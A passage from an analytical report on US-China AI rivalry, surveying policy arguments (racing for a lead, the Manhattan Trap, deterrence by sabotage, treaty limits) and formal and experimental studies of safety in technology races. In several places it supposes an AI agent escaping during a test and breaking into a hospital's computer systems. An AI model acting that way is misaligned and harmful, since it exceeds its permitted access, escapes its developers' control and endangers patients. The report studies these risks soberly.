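A second group accepts that AI is dangerous and concludes that the more careful country should be far ahead when the danger comes. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes this case in detail. It is pessimistic about talks and argues that if Beijing will not co-operate, near-equal capabilities would probably set off a race to the bottom. CNAS wants the United States to extend its advantage as far as it can. It also considers China's weak safety culture a greater source of catastrophic risk than any gap in diplomacy, so it argues that getting other countries to adopt American AI might do more for safety than a limited agreement would.

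Other advocates of a lead are thinking of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that whoever had it would dominate those without it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". If someone is going to dominate, these advocates would prefer it to be a democracy. A country far enough ahead could also slow down at the most dangerous point without losing its lead.

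American policy has mostly stressed getting ahead. The Trump administration's AI action plan of July 2025 consisted largely of cuts to regulation in the name of competitiveness. That December, Trump wrote that America's lead "won't last long" if fifty states each had their own rules and approvals. In September 2026, asked whether the industry should slow down, he replied that "whoever wins AI wins" and presented winning as a way to help manage the risks, according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States.

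Trump softened his tone in November, telling CBS, "I don't mind guardrails." He was open to working with Democrats on them but still opposed regulations that would leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) notes that he did not make clear how far he would go. He also claimed in the interview that China had no guardrails, according to Financial Express' *China has no guardrails*, but China has incident-reporting rules.

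A lead makes the world safer only if it is large and the leader uses it to work on safety. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Theft of model weights could shorten that. Johnson's objection to a moratorium also shows how hard it is to use a lead at all, because if any pause risks losing the race, the leader never has time to spare.

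The careful country might also lose the race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that at most one side can win and that nothing guarantees it will be the United States. They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American attempt to get there first could provoke China into racing.

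Sarah Kreps defends speed for another reason in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume of opposing essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before general-purpose AI matures, when states cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. She compares it with 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow's uncertainty about each other fed crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that developing AI faster would shorten the dangerous period and leave less time for miscalculation.

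She assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published test results, the scale of training and the use of computing power. So the most interesting case for speed needs much of the same information sharing as the case for a security culture. She concedes that a state may be at a disadvantage if it is open about its progress while its rival is not. In the same volume, Miles Brundage objects that speed itself causes accidents, since developers under pressure cut corners on safety.

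### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing to superintelligence makes sense only if the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and if states understand this and act rationally to survive. The paper grants both assumptions and argues that together they make racing extremely dangerous.

The most immediate danger is war. An AI that gave a decisive advantage would have to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent, so a rival that saw it coming would fear for its existence and might attack the data centres before the work was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the racing state to avoid this:

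- The rival has not grasped what superintelligence means, in which case it isn't racing and there is nobody to beat.
- The project stays secret, which is unlikely when it needs so much electricity, construction and equipment.
- The rival holds off because it thinks it can still win, which requires a very close race.

In a close race, both sides put almost everything into building advanced AI first, and the leader loses the time it was supposed to spend on safety. If the leader is far enough ahead to have time to make its system safe, its lead is also large enough to provoke the other side to attack.

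Loss of control is the next danger. A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in ability, because gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. But a sudden jump also gives engineers the least time to work out how to control the system. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely a loss of control is, but they argue that the assumptions behind racing make it more likely and more harmful. Even success could endanger a democracy, because a handful of people with a machine that can overpower foreign armies could also overpower their own country's courts and legislature.

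The two authors conclude that the great powers face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same, and races only if it expects a race. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Their illustrative scores for the trust dilemma, read in the way their argument requires, give each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back unless it thinks the other is more than about 89 per cent likely to race.

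The numbers are only illustrative, but the conclusion depends on them. Anyone who thinks winning alone is better than mutual restraint would replace the 2 with, say, 12, which produces a prisoner's dilemma. The Lowy Institute essay makes roughly this argument when it claims that fear of defeat will drive both governments to race even if they know the technology is unsafe.

Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows how better information could change a government's decision. Suppose the US government believes there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. If it cares only about survival and fears both outcomes equally, it will build the superintelligence. If inspections convinced it that the Chinese risk was only 5 per cent, it would hold back, even though the technology had not changed.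 This is a strong argument for situational awareness, provided inspections could be that convincing.

The trap applies only to those who want to race to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological lead without joining that race, and much of the CNAS programme, such as more talent and computing capacity, could count as this. In the RAND and University of Pennsylvania volume, James Fearon also doubts the assumption of a decisive advantage. He argues that defenders could use decoys, move weapons unpredictably and keep key systems off networks, and that an attacker could never test a disarming strike in the real world. If he is right, both the case for racing and the trap are weaker. But Karl Mueller replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could still start a war.

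### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from the same fear and predicts a standoff. If one state nears superintelligence, its rivals are in danger whether it keeps control of the system or loses it, so they will disable the project before it is finished. Because every government can foresee this, none dares to bid for dominance. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), compares it to the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and argues that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

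A state would have a series of escalating options. The mildest is spying on a developer's messages. Next, hackers or insiders could secretly spoil a training run or make chips fail more often. After that come open cyberattacks on data centres and their power plants, then missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles are probably unnecessary because sabotage costs so much less than defence. A single unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Putting a huge data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. The standoff needs no treaty or trust, which makes it attractive to governments that are hostile to each other.

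It does, however, need upkeep. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a hands-off policy towards AI companies and want governments to explain their escalation ladders, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from everyday services. These are largely confidence-building measures, so even this form of the competition argument requires rivals to talk to each other.

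The premise is that each side can see enough of the other's work to know when to strike, and can make the threat believable. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney splits the argument into three claims and gives each a rough probability. He estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he puts the chance that China would carry out attacks that delay the American work by at least six months at about 60 per cent, and the chance that Washington would then back down at about 60 per cent as well. This gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three claims hold. The figures are one analyst's guesses, but they show that a result can be unlikely even when each step towards it is plausible.

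One weakness is that the threshold for an attack is unclear. A missile launch is a single event, while a developer can add chips and enlarge its training runs gradually, with no step that clearly justifies an attack. Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter, as when Russia has to guess what NATO would shoot down, and that a state could start with small attacks, which would show where its limits lay.

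The second reply works only if the victim recognises the attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend covert sabotage partly because training runs often fail unpredictably, which makes sabotage hard to recognise. But a victim who mistakes sabotage for a software bug won't take it as a warning.

Another problem, Delaney notes, is that a sudden algorithmic breakthrough could catch China unawares, as could scepticism among influential Chinese people that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Poor security makes it easier to spy on a rival's progress, so he lists deliberately not seeking the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that supporters of MAIM might want. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep model weights away from terrorists, and it is hard to see how a company could stay open to a rival's intelligence service while keeping everyone else out.

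Finally, the threat of sabotage deters only bids for dominance. No government would wreck a data centre to stop another escaped AI agent from getting into a hospital's computer systems, so the standoff could work perfectly and still not prevent most AI accidents.

### The hawkish case against dialogue

Some critics think advocates of a shared security culture expect too much of Beijing. Of the four areas CNAS examines, it rates the potential for US-China co-operation highest on catastrophic risks, at medium-low, and rates it low on the norms of AI warfare. On the critics' view, officials could do more good by strengthening American industry than by holding talks.

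CNAS also believes that the emphasis on catastrophe has already reduced the United States' influence. Some developing countries suspect that strict safety rules would hold them back, and China can win them over with a more hopeful message about growth. This is a fair warning about public diplomacy, but it applies much less to a technical line between two governments, which few people in other countries would notice.

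The pessimistic assessment that CNAS published in April 2025 is now partly out of date. In 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a line for serious AI incidents. China was therefore willing to agree to a channel, although that does not show that it will send honest warnings. CNAS does support some diplomacy. It wants Washington to expand its efforts on norms for military AI and nuclear command, and to pursue AI safety more discreetly, but it rejects the idea that such efforts could replace a lead.

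### The case for binding limits

Critics on the opposite side think channels are not enough. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe that building superintelligence with anything like today's methods could lead to human extinction. Advance notice would not make such a training run safe, so they want governments to prevent it.

Their draft agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans AI training runs above 10^24 calculations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would already cover models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about four times the limit to train. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

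The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms cut the calculations needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 calculations today would take about 4 × 10^22 in three years, so a limit on computing power alone would soon allow systems it was meant to ban.

Scher and colleagues propose enforcing the agreement first through measures such as sanctions, with cyberattacks and military strikes as a last resort. This resembles deterrence by sabotage, but with a published threshold and inspectors to check whether it has been crossed. It would remove much of the doubt about when an attack was justified, but would require a far more demanding agreement.

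They regard communication as a beginning. They say governments could take some steps now, including setting up AI hotlines between American and Chinese officials. Their hypothetical path to a treaty starts with joint declarations and some exchange of information, then adds secure channels, yearly confidential disclosures and notice of large training runs, and only after that sets binding limits.

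Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and that it would give up America's lead and might expose secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that armed forces would renounce abilities they want, and expect any treaty without verification to fail. For verification, the draft treaty relies on inspectors counting the thousands of expensive, specialised chips that frontier AI needs. But in the RAND and University of Pennsylvania volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are often so alike that inspectors would have to look deep into both military and commercial secrets. They prefer a "cartel" of leading states and companies that makes military systems visibly different from civilian ones, for example through special hardware or watermarks.

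### Claims that evidence could test

This dispute is partly about values, such as how much a country should risk to avoid domination by another, and partly about machines that nobody has built. But each position also rests on claims about how companies and governments behave, and those claims could be tested against evidence.

| Claim | Who relies on it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
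| Developers that cut corners pay for the harm | Those who trust customers and courts | Serious incidents in which outsiders bear the loss and the developer keeps its customers and investors |
| Competition keeps safety standards up | Those who trust customers and courts | Developers that shorten tests or relax safeguards when a rival gets close |
| Armed forces notice unreliable systems in time | Those who trust generals to reject them | Officers who follow confident but wrong advice from a machine |
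| A leader uses its lead to make AI safer | Supporters of staying well ahead | A leader that keeps up its pace however large its lead becomes |
| States prefer mutual restraint to winning alone | Katzke and Futerman | Governments that race even when they are confident that the rival has stopped |
| Rivals can see a dangerous project in time | Supporters of sabotage and of verified limits | Major advances that take rival intelligence services by surprise |
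| Sabotage produces restraint | Supporters of sabotage | Victims that retaliate, or that hide their work and speed up |
| Talks with China yield little | Hawkish critics of dialogue | Chinese warnings that arrive quickly and prove accurate |
| Channels prepare the way for limits | Supporters of a treaty | Hotlines that last for decades without any agreed limits following |

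## What formal models of technology races show

Economists and political scientists use formal models to study questions about incentives, such as whether a developer gains by cutting corners and whether a government becomes more careful as it learns more about its rival. In these models, a few imaginary competitors choose between speed and safety under fixed rules. The models cannot predict what Washington or Beijing will do, but they can show which assumptions a conclusion depends on. In several models, learning how capable a rival is can make both sides less careful.

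### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, meaning its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

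For example, suppose a team with capability 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.5, while a weaker team with capability 0.6 chooses 0.2. The scores are 0.3 and 0.4, so the weaker team wins, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent instead of 50.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and m, with every value equally likely. Capability matters more when m is large, because dropping precautions can add at most 1 to a team's score.

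Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. In their first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, since teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

With two teams, both choose the same safety level s and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount t, its chance of winning rises by t/m. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the higher chance of winning raises the team's expected payoff by t × se/m. But its AI is now riskier in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by t/2. The two effects cancel when s = m/(2e). Since s cannot exceed 1, the safety level is min(1, m/(2e)).

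In the case where both teams know both capabilities, the leader is ahead by d and has safety level s. The laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety level to just below s − d. Overtaking is then worth about s − d to the laggard, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The laggard gains by overtaking only if s is greater than d/e, so the leader sets its safety level at min(1, d/e) to deter the laggard. At maximum enmity, a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If the teams are equally capable, neither takes any precautions.

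The average risk depends on how often each lead occurs. Small leads are more common than large ones, and a lead d has probability density 2(m − d)/m². With m = 1 and e = 1, the average risk is the integral of 2(1 − d)² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. With m = 2 and e = 1, leads above 1 carry no risk, so the average risk is the integral of (1 − d)(2 − d)/2 from 0 to 1, which is 5/12. Both results match the general formulas that Armstrong and colleagues give for any number of teams.

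In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, x, and chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), capped at 1. The table shows the risk of disaster that the formulas give for two teams.

| Range of capability (m) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
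| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the safest condition is for competitors to know neither their own capability nor their rival's. Compared with knowing only their own, knowing both increases the risk in two rows, makes no difference in the first, and reduces it in the third.

Knowing both teams' capabilities becomes more dangerous when skill matters a great deal. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too. Teams that know both capabilities cut corners whenever those capabilities are close, even if both teams are strong. At m = 4 and e = 1, the risk is 8 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 23 per cent when each also knows its rival's.

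Armstrong and colleagues assume that every precaution slows a team down, so the link between racing and lower safety is partly built into their model. Even so, rivalry does not always cause a race to the bottom. With m = 2 and no information, two teams with maximum enmity still take every precaution, but five teams in the same position would run a 60 per cent risk of disaster. The number of competitors matters for the United States and China because each has several companies in the race.

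### When luck decides part of the race

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They again define performance as capability minus safety, and call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. In their formula, a team with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 1, 73 per cent when it is 10, and more than 99 per cent when it is 50.

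More decisive races, in which even the smallest edge determines the winner, are usually more dangerous because both states have a strong reason to cut safety. A state gains very little by cutting corners if luck mostly determines the winner.

Revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. If states discover that they are far apart, the laggard tries less hard and the leader can be more careful. If they discover that they are close, both cut safety drastically. The second effect dominates when the race is highly decisive, meaning that luck has little influence on who wins. As luck becomes more important, cutting corners in a close race gains less, and states that know each other's capabilities quickly restore their precautions. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly, because a weak one still fears that it is behind.

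In one example, with m = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, the two effects balance at a decisiveness of about 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time. Knowing both rivals' capabilities reduces risk when decisiveness is lower than that and increases it when decisiveness is higher. Even in a race without luck, this knowledge is harmful only if skill matters enough compared with cutting corners. Skill has to matter more when the rivals are less hostile, which explains the third row of the table.

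Emery-Xu and colleagues also broaden the meaning of enmity, which can be high because two states are old rivals or because losing would badly damage a state's security. Even bitter rivals would have little reason to take great risks to develop slightly better fighter jets. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" describes a race with very high enmity because of the stakes, regardless of his view of China.

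One of their examples of decisiveness is the early history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 44 tons to one pound, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, American officials could forecast fairly accurately how long the remaining work would take. Spending rose sharply, and the United States went ahead with the Trinity test in 1945 although Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues had calculated that this was unlikely but still worried. Growing decisiveness may help explain the change, but the United States had also entered the war, and greater enmity would have had the same effect.

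In the basic version of the model, only the winner's precautions affect the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues also tried a version in which the loser's precautions matter too, because states run risky tests long before anyone wins. Each state then chooses less safety, since precautions slow it down as much as before but it gets only part of the benefit. With enmity of 0.9, equal responsibility for the risk and no knowledge of capabilities, safety can fall by 45 per cent. This version suits the hospital case better, because the agent escaped during a test, when its developer had not won the race.

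### Laggards that gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked as preliminary, studies whether a state that is behind gives up or gambles. In its model, two states race over many turns. Each turn, they see how much the other knows about a technology and decide whether to deploy it or wait. Waiting gives a state time to learn, and a state that knows more can deploy an equally capable system more safely. At the highest level of knowledge, it can deploy without risk.

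A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows when a laggard would risk a disaster for a chance of winning. Suppose the laggard is sure to lose the race unless it deploys its system now. If it deploys, it has a 9 per cent chance of winning, an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and an 80 per cent chance of failing harmlessly and losing the race. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −e, where e is the level of enmity between the rivals. If e is 0.9, waiting is worth −0.9 and deploying is worth −0.83 on average, so the laggard deploys. If e is 0.5, waiting is worth −0.5 and deploying −0.51, so it waits.

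A laggard therefore gambles only if it badly wants to avoid losing and already has something that might work. Stafford and colleagues find that if either condition is missing, the shared risk is lower while the laggard stays behind. If both hold, the risk can fall when the laggard catches up, because the laggard can then compete with a system it understands better. The leader may also take more risks against a desperate laggard, hoping to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

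This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which an exact tie is the worst case. The results differ because Stafford and colleagues let two equal teams wait and learn, while in the earlier model they can compete only by cutting safety. Both results could matter for American limits on chip exports to China. Such limits might keep China far enough behind to discourage it, or leave it behind but still able to gamble. Stafford and colleagues warn against trying to manage the gap based on their model, and think reducing enmity may work better. In their model, more enmity never lowers the risk.

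### Safety improvements that increase risk

Risk compensation occurs when people take an action more often or more recklessly because it has become safer. Stafford and colleagues show how it could cancel the benefit of an improvement in AI safety. In one example, enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead, and each state can deploy either its most powerful system or, if it knows enough, a weaker one it understands better.

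If the most powerful system causes a disaster more than about 20 per cent of the time, both states can hold back at first, and they deploy only the safer version if the laggard catches up. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard still holds back, but both states would deploy their most powerful systems if it caught up. Below about 17 per cent, both states deploy their most powerful systems at every stage.

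If researchers cut the risk of each such deployment from 21 to 16 per cent, and the other values in the example stay the same, the chance that the whole race ends in disaster rises from about 4 to about 17 per cent. Even cutting the risk of each deployment to 5 per cent would leave the overall risk slightly higher than at the start.

These figures assume that states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available, but real rivals might do worse. If they were already deploying their most powerful systems, the same improvement would reduce the risk. Rivals are more likely to be doing this when enmity is high, so sharing safety research may help most between bitter rivals, although they are the least likely to agree to it.

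CSET worries that safety advice could help a competitor field its systems sooner, and Stafford and colleagues show that earlier deployment can harm both sides. They suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share a safety method until it removes most of the danger, or work first on making a less powerful system safe. If researchers wait, though, a rival that is going to deploy anyway will do so without the method.

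### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman) relies on inspections to show each state that the other is holding back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), also a preliminary draft, asks whether the leader could instead persuade its rival to hold back by sharing technology. In this second model, research yields useful discoveries along the way and, at an unknown point, a breakthrough that ends the race. It can also cause accidents that harm both states.

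Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the laggard resumes research or the leader stops sharing, both states race. While the deal holds, the laggard gets technology without paying for research, the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting.

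If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a large gap is enough to prevent a race, because a laggard with almost no hope of winning has no reason to continue. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. If ordinary discoveries are worth more, the laggard may keep going however far behind it is, and the deal may work only within a narrow range of gaps, which they call the Goldilocks effect. In their example, both sides accept only when the gap is two discoveries. At a gap of one, the laggard refuses because it might still win. At three or more, the leader refuses because it no longer fears the laggard enough to give anything away.

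High stakes can help here, because a leader has more reason to make an offer when losing would be worse for it. In the example, losing the race reduces a state's utility by four times as much per period as doing research does. If the two reductions are equal, the leader prefers to race at any gap.

A leader that wants a laggard to stop racing can sometimes make a more credible offer by sharing technology than by promising cash. A laggard that takes the cash and stops racing falls further behind, so the leader has less reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and would rather race while it still has a chance. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

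The deal can survive when one state cannot see whether the other is complying. In one version, the laggard can do research secretly but may choose not to if the breakthrough is probably far off or accidents are likely and damaging, because an accident would expose the research. In another version, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over something on a fixed schedule. Stafford and Trager modeled these problems separately, so the results do not show that a deal would survive if neither state could check the other.

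Stafford and Trager's precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered civilian technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. An AI version would require the United States to send China technology it now tries to withhold, and China to accept that the United States would reach the breakthrough first. Neither government has shown any wish to do this. Their model also leaves out investment in safety, so it shows how states might avoid a race but not how carefully the leader would develop the technology.

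Information about a rival can help in a contest that goes on for years, because a state can make its own restraint depend on the rival's. In a single contest, the state can use that information only to decide how hard to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies share the risk of disaster. When that risk is low, the companies race perpetually. High risk rules out a perpetual race, but hidden capabilities make it harder for the companies to keep to a slower pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a common form of concealment, in which rivals can see a company's internal capabilities only after a deployment lag.

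### Disasters worse than defeat

Whether states race depends heavily on how they weigh disaster against defeat. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a state's security is its own AI capability minus a fraction of its rival's. Pausing therefore always makes a state less secure if its rival continues, and both end up with less safety than would be best for the world. But the formula for what states want leaves out disaster, so racing is to be expected. The paper justifies this omission on the grounds that defeat is an immediate threat and misaligned AI a future one. Some politicians may see it that way, but then the result depends on their short-sightedness.

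*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause. It sets the harm from losing control of superintelligence as high as the states believe it to be. If the winner has been racing, it has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers. A pause removes that risk, and a pausing state can still win later.

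Take two equally capable states in a contest where the winner gets everything. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If the states are fairly sure that they can build superintelligence, the formulas give these results:

- If a catastrophe costs less than about 1.6, both states race.
- If it costs between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and otherwise races.
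- If it costs more than about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

When Roussel and colleagues double the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Confident predictions of a breakthrough could therefore make a pause harder to agree on. If one state is well ahead, another possible outcome is that the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it.

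The thresholds also correspond to levels of enmity on Armstrong and colleagues' scale, where low enmity means that a disaster is much worse than a defeat. A cost of 1.6 corresponds to enmity of about 0.38, and a cost of 8.9 to about 0.10. So a state would pause alone only if it minded defeat very little compared with disaster.

Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing and that a moratorium may be closer to states' self-interest than people think. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their politics do not affect the algebra, but their claim about where governments now stand is much less secure than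 the algebra.

### Which kinds of knowledge the models cover

The finding that information can increase risk refers to information about a rival's capability. It applies to Ruhl's proposed notices of major training runs, which might reveal that the race is closer than a government had thought, and to exchanged test results if they show how powerful a model is. Whether such information would do more good than harm depends on how decisive the race is, which nobody has measured.

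In all of these models, each state chooses its safety effort without seeing its rival's, and predicts what the rival will do from its incentives. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a real race might reach the equilibrium gradually, with each team lowering its safety a little after the others do. Teams would then need some idea of each other's precautions, and seeing a rival cut them would make the race more dangerous. Seeing a rival maintain them might make it safer, but testing this would require a different model or experiments with human subjects.

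In Stafford and Trager's model, knowing whether a rival is keeping a promise makes restraint easier to sustain, although restraint is sometimes possible without that knowledge.

The models barely address notification of a specific accident. Stafford and Trager include accidents, but they assume that both states learn of them automatically and that neither can hide one or mistake it for an attack. Incident channels exist because those assumptions can fail. The models are therefore not evidence against a message telling Beijing that an American AI agent has broken into a Chinese hospital by mistake.

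Such a message can still reveal capability, which could make China hurry in a close and decisive race. Stafford and Trager's version with secret research also implies that a state would want to hide an accident that would expose forbidden work. A channel might therefore work better if the two governments agreed not to treat a notice as proof of a broken promise.

### What the models take for granted

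These models represent each state as a single actor with consistent aims. Roussel and colleagues admit that policy comes from many people with their own interests, including politicians who face elections. A government may also want restraint while a company races a domestic competitor, or push ahead while its engineers ask for more tests.

Formal models of technology races usually have one prize, and the race ends when somebody wins it. In reality, developers earn money from each new AI system, and the loser may still build its own version and cause a disaster later. Stafford and Trager include the smaller rewards along the way, and in their model these rewards determine whether a large gap between developers can prevent a race.

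Small changes to how bad a model assumes defeat to be can also reverse its result. The race model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats domination by a rival as being as bad as a catastrophe such as nuclear war. The paper acknowledges that states would probably prefer being conquered by humans to being destroyed by AI, and that correcting for this could make breaking an agreement more tempting. A state in this model is deciding whether to start racing, and a milder penalty for losing gives it less reason to hold back. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the same correction lowers enmity and makes the teams more careful, because they are already racing and have less reason to cut corners if losing is bearable.

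Finally, the models assume that competitors know the risks they are taking. A team that chooses a safety level of 0.9 knows that its AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. No frontier AI developer knows its own figure that precisely, and one that believes it has chosen 0.9 may have chosen 0.6. Better testing or employees who report faults could correct that mistake, but the assumption leaves no role for either in the models.

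## What experiments and simulated crises show

Besides building formal models, researchers have studied how people behave in simulated races, using paid volunteers in a simplified contest and officials and experts in invented crises. One question for both kinds of study is whether openness backfires. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a theoretical paper, predicts that the side that is behind may rush out an unsafe system if it learns that its rival is close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The experiments provide some evidence about how people react to a rival they can see, but very little about whether talking to the rival helps.

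### A race between volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, which gives nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

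Players also earned points each round. If both chose safe, each got 1 point, and if both chose unsafe, each got 2. If their choices differed, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe player got 0.6.

Unsafe choices carried a private risk, and only the size of that risk differed between the three groups. A winner who had chosen unsafe in every round had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance, depending on the group, of a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. A winner who had chosen unsafe in half the rounds faced half that risk, and losers faced none. For a race of nine rounds, these rules give a player the following average earnings in points.

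| The player's choices | The rival's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The second row shows that a player can win the whole prize by playing one unsafe round against a safe rival. In a nine-round race, doing so carries a setback risk of only 10 per cent, even in the most dangerous group. Emery-Xu and colleagues would call this a highly decisive race, and their model predicts a lot of corner-cutting in it.

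Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, with 97 in the 10 per cent group, 104 in the 60 per cent group and 139 in the 90 per cent group. From the second round on, players cut corners more often than not, choosing unsafe 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group and 56 per cent in each of the other two. Before collecting any data, the researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, but they found practically no difference. Players' appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict unsafe play either.

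The 10 per cent group does look more reckless, by about a third of a standard deviation. But the researchers added that group after seeing the earlier results, and about 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. The difference is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for nationality, other personal characteristics and the pairing of players.

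### How players reacted to each other

Throughout the race, players could see each other's last choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. The instructions gave them no way to exchange messages.

The clearest pattern is that players imitate their rivals. In the simplest analysis that includes the rival's behaviour, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen unsafe. A player otherwise equally likely to choose either option would then have about a 70 per cent chance of choosing unsafe. The effect is weaker in a separate analysis that allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout. For a player who had just chosen safe in a level race, the odds were about 1.3 times as high in that analysis, compared with 1.9 in the corresponding version of the main analysis. The lower estimate narrowly misses the usual cut-off for statistical significance.

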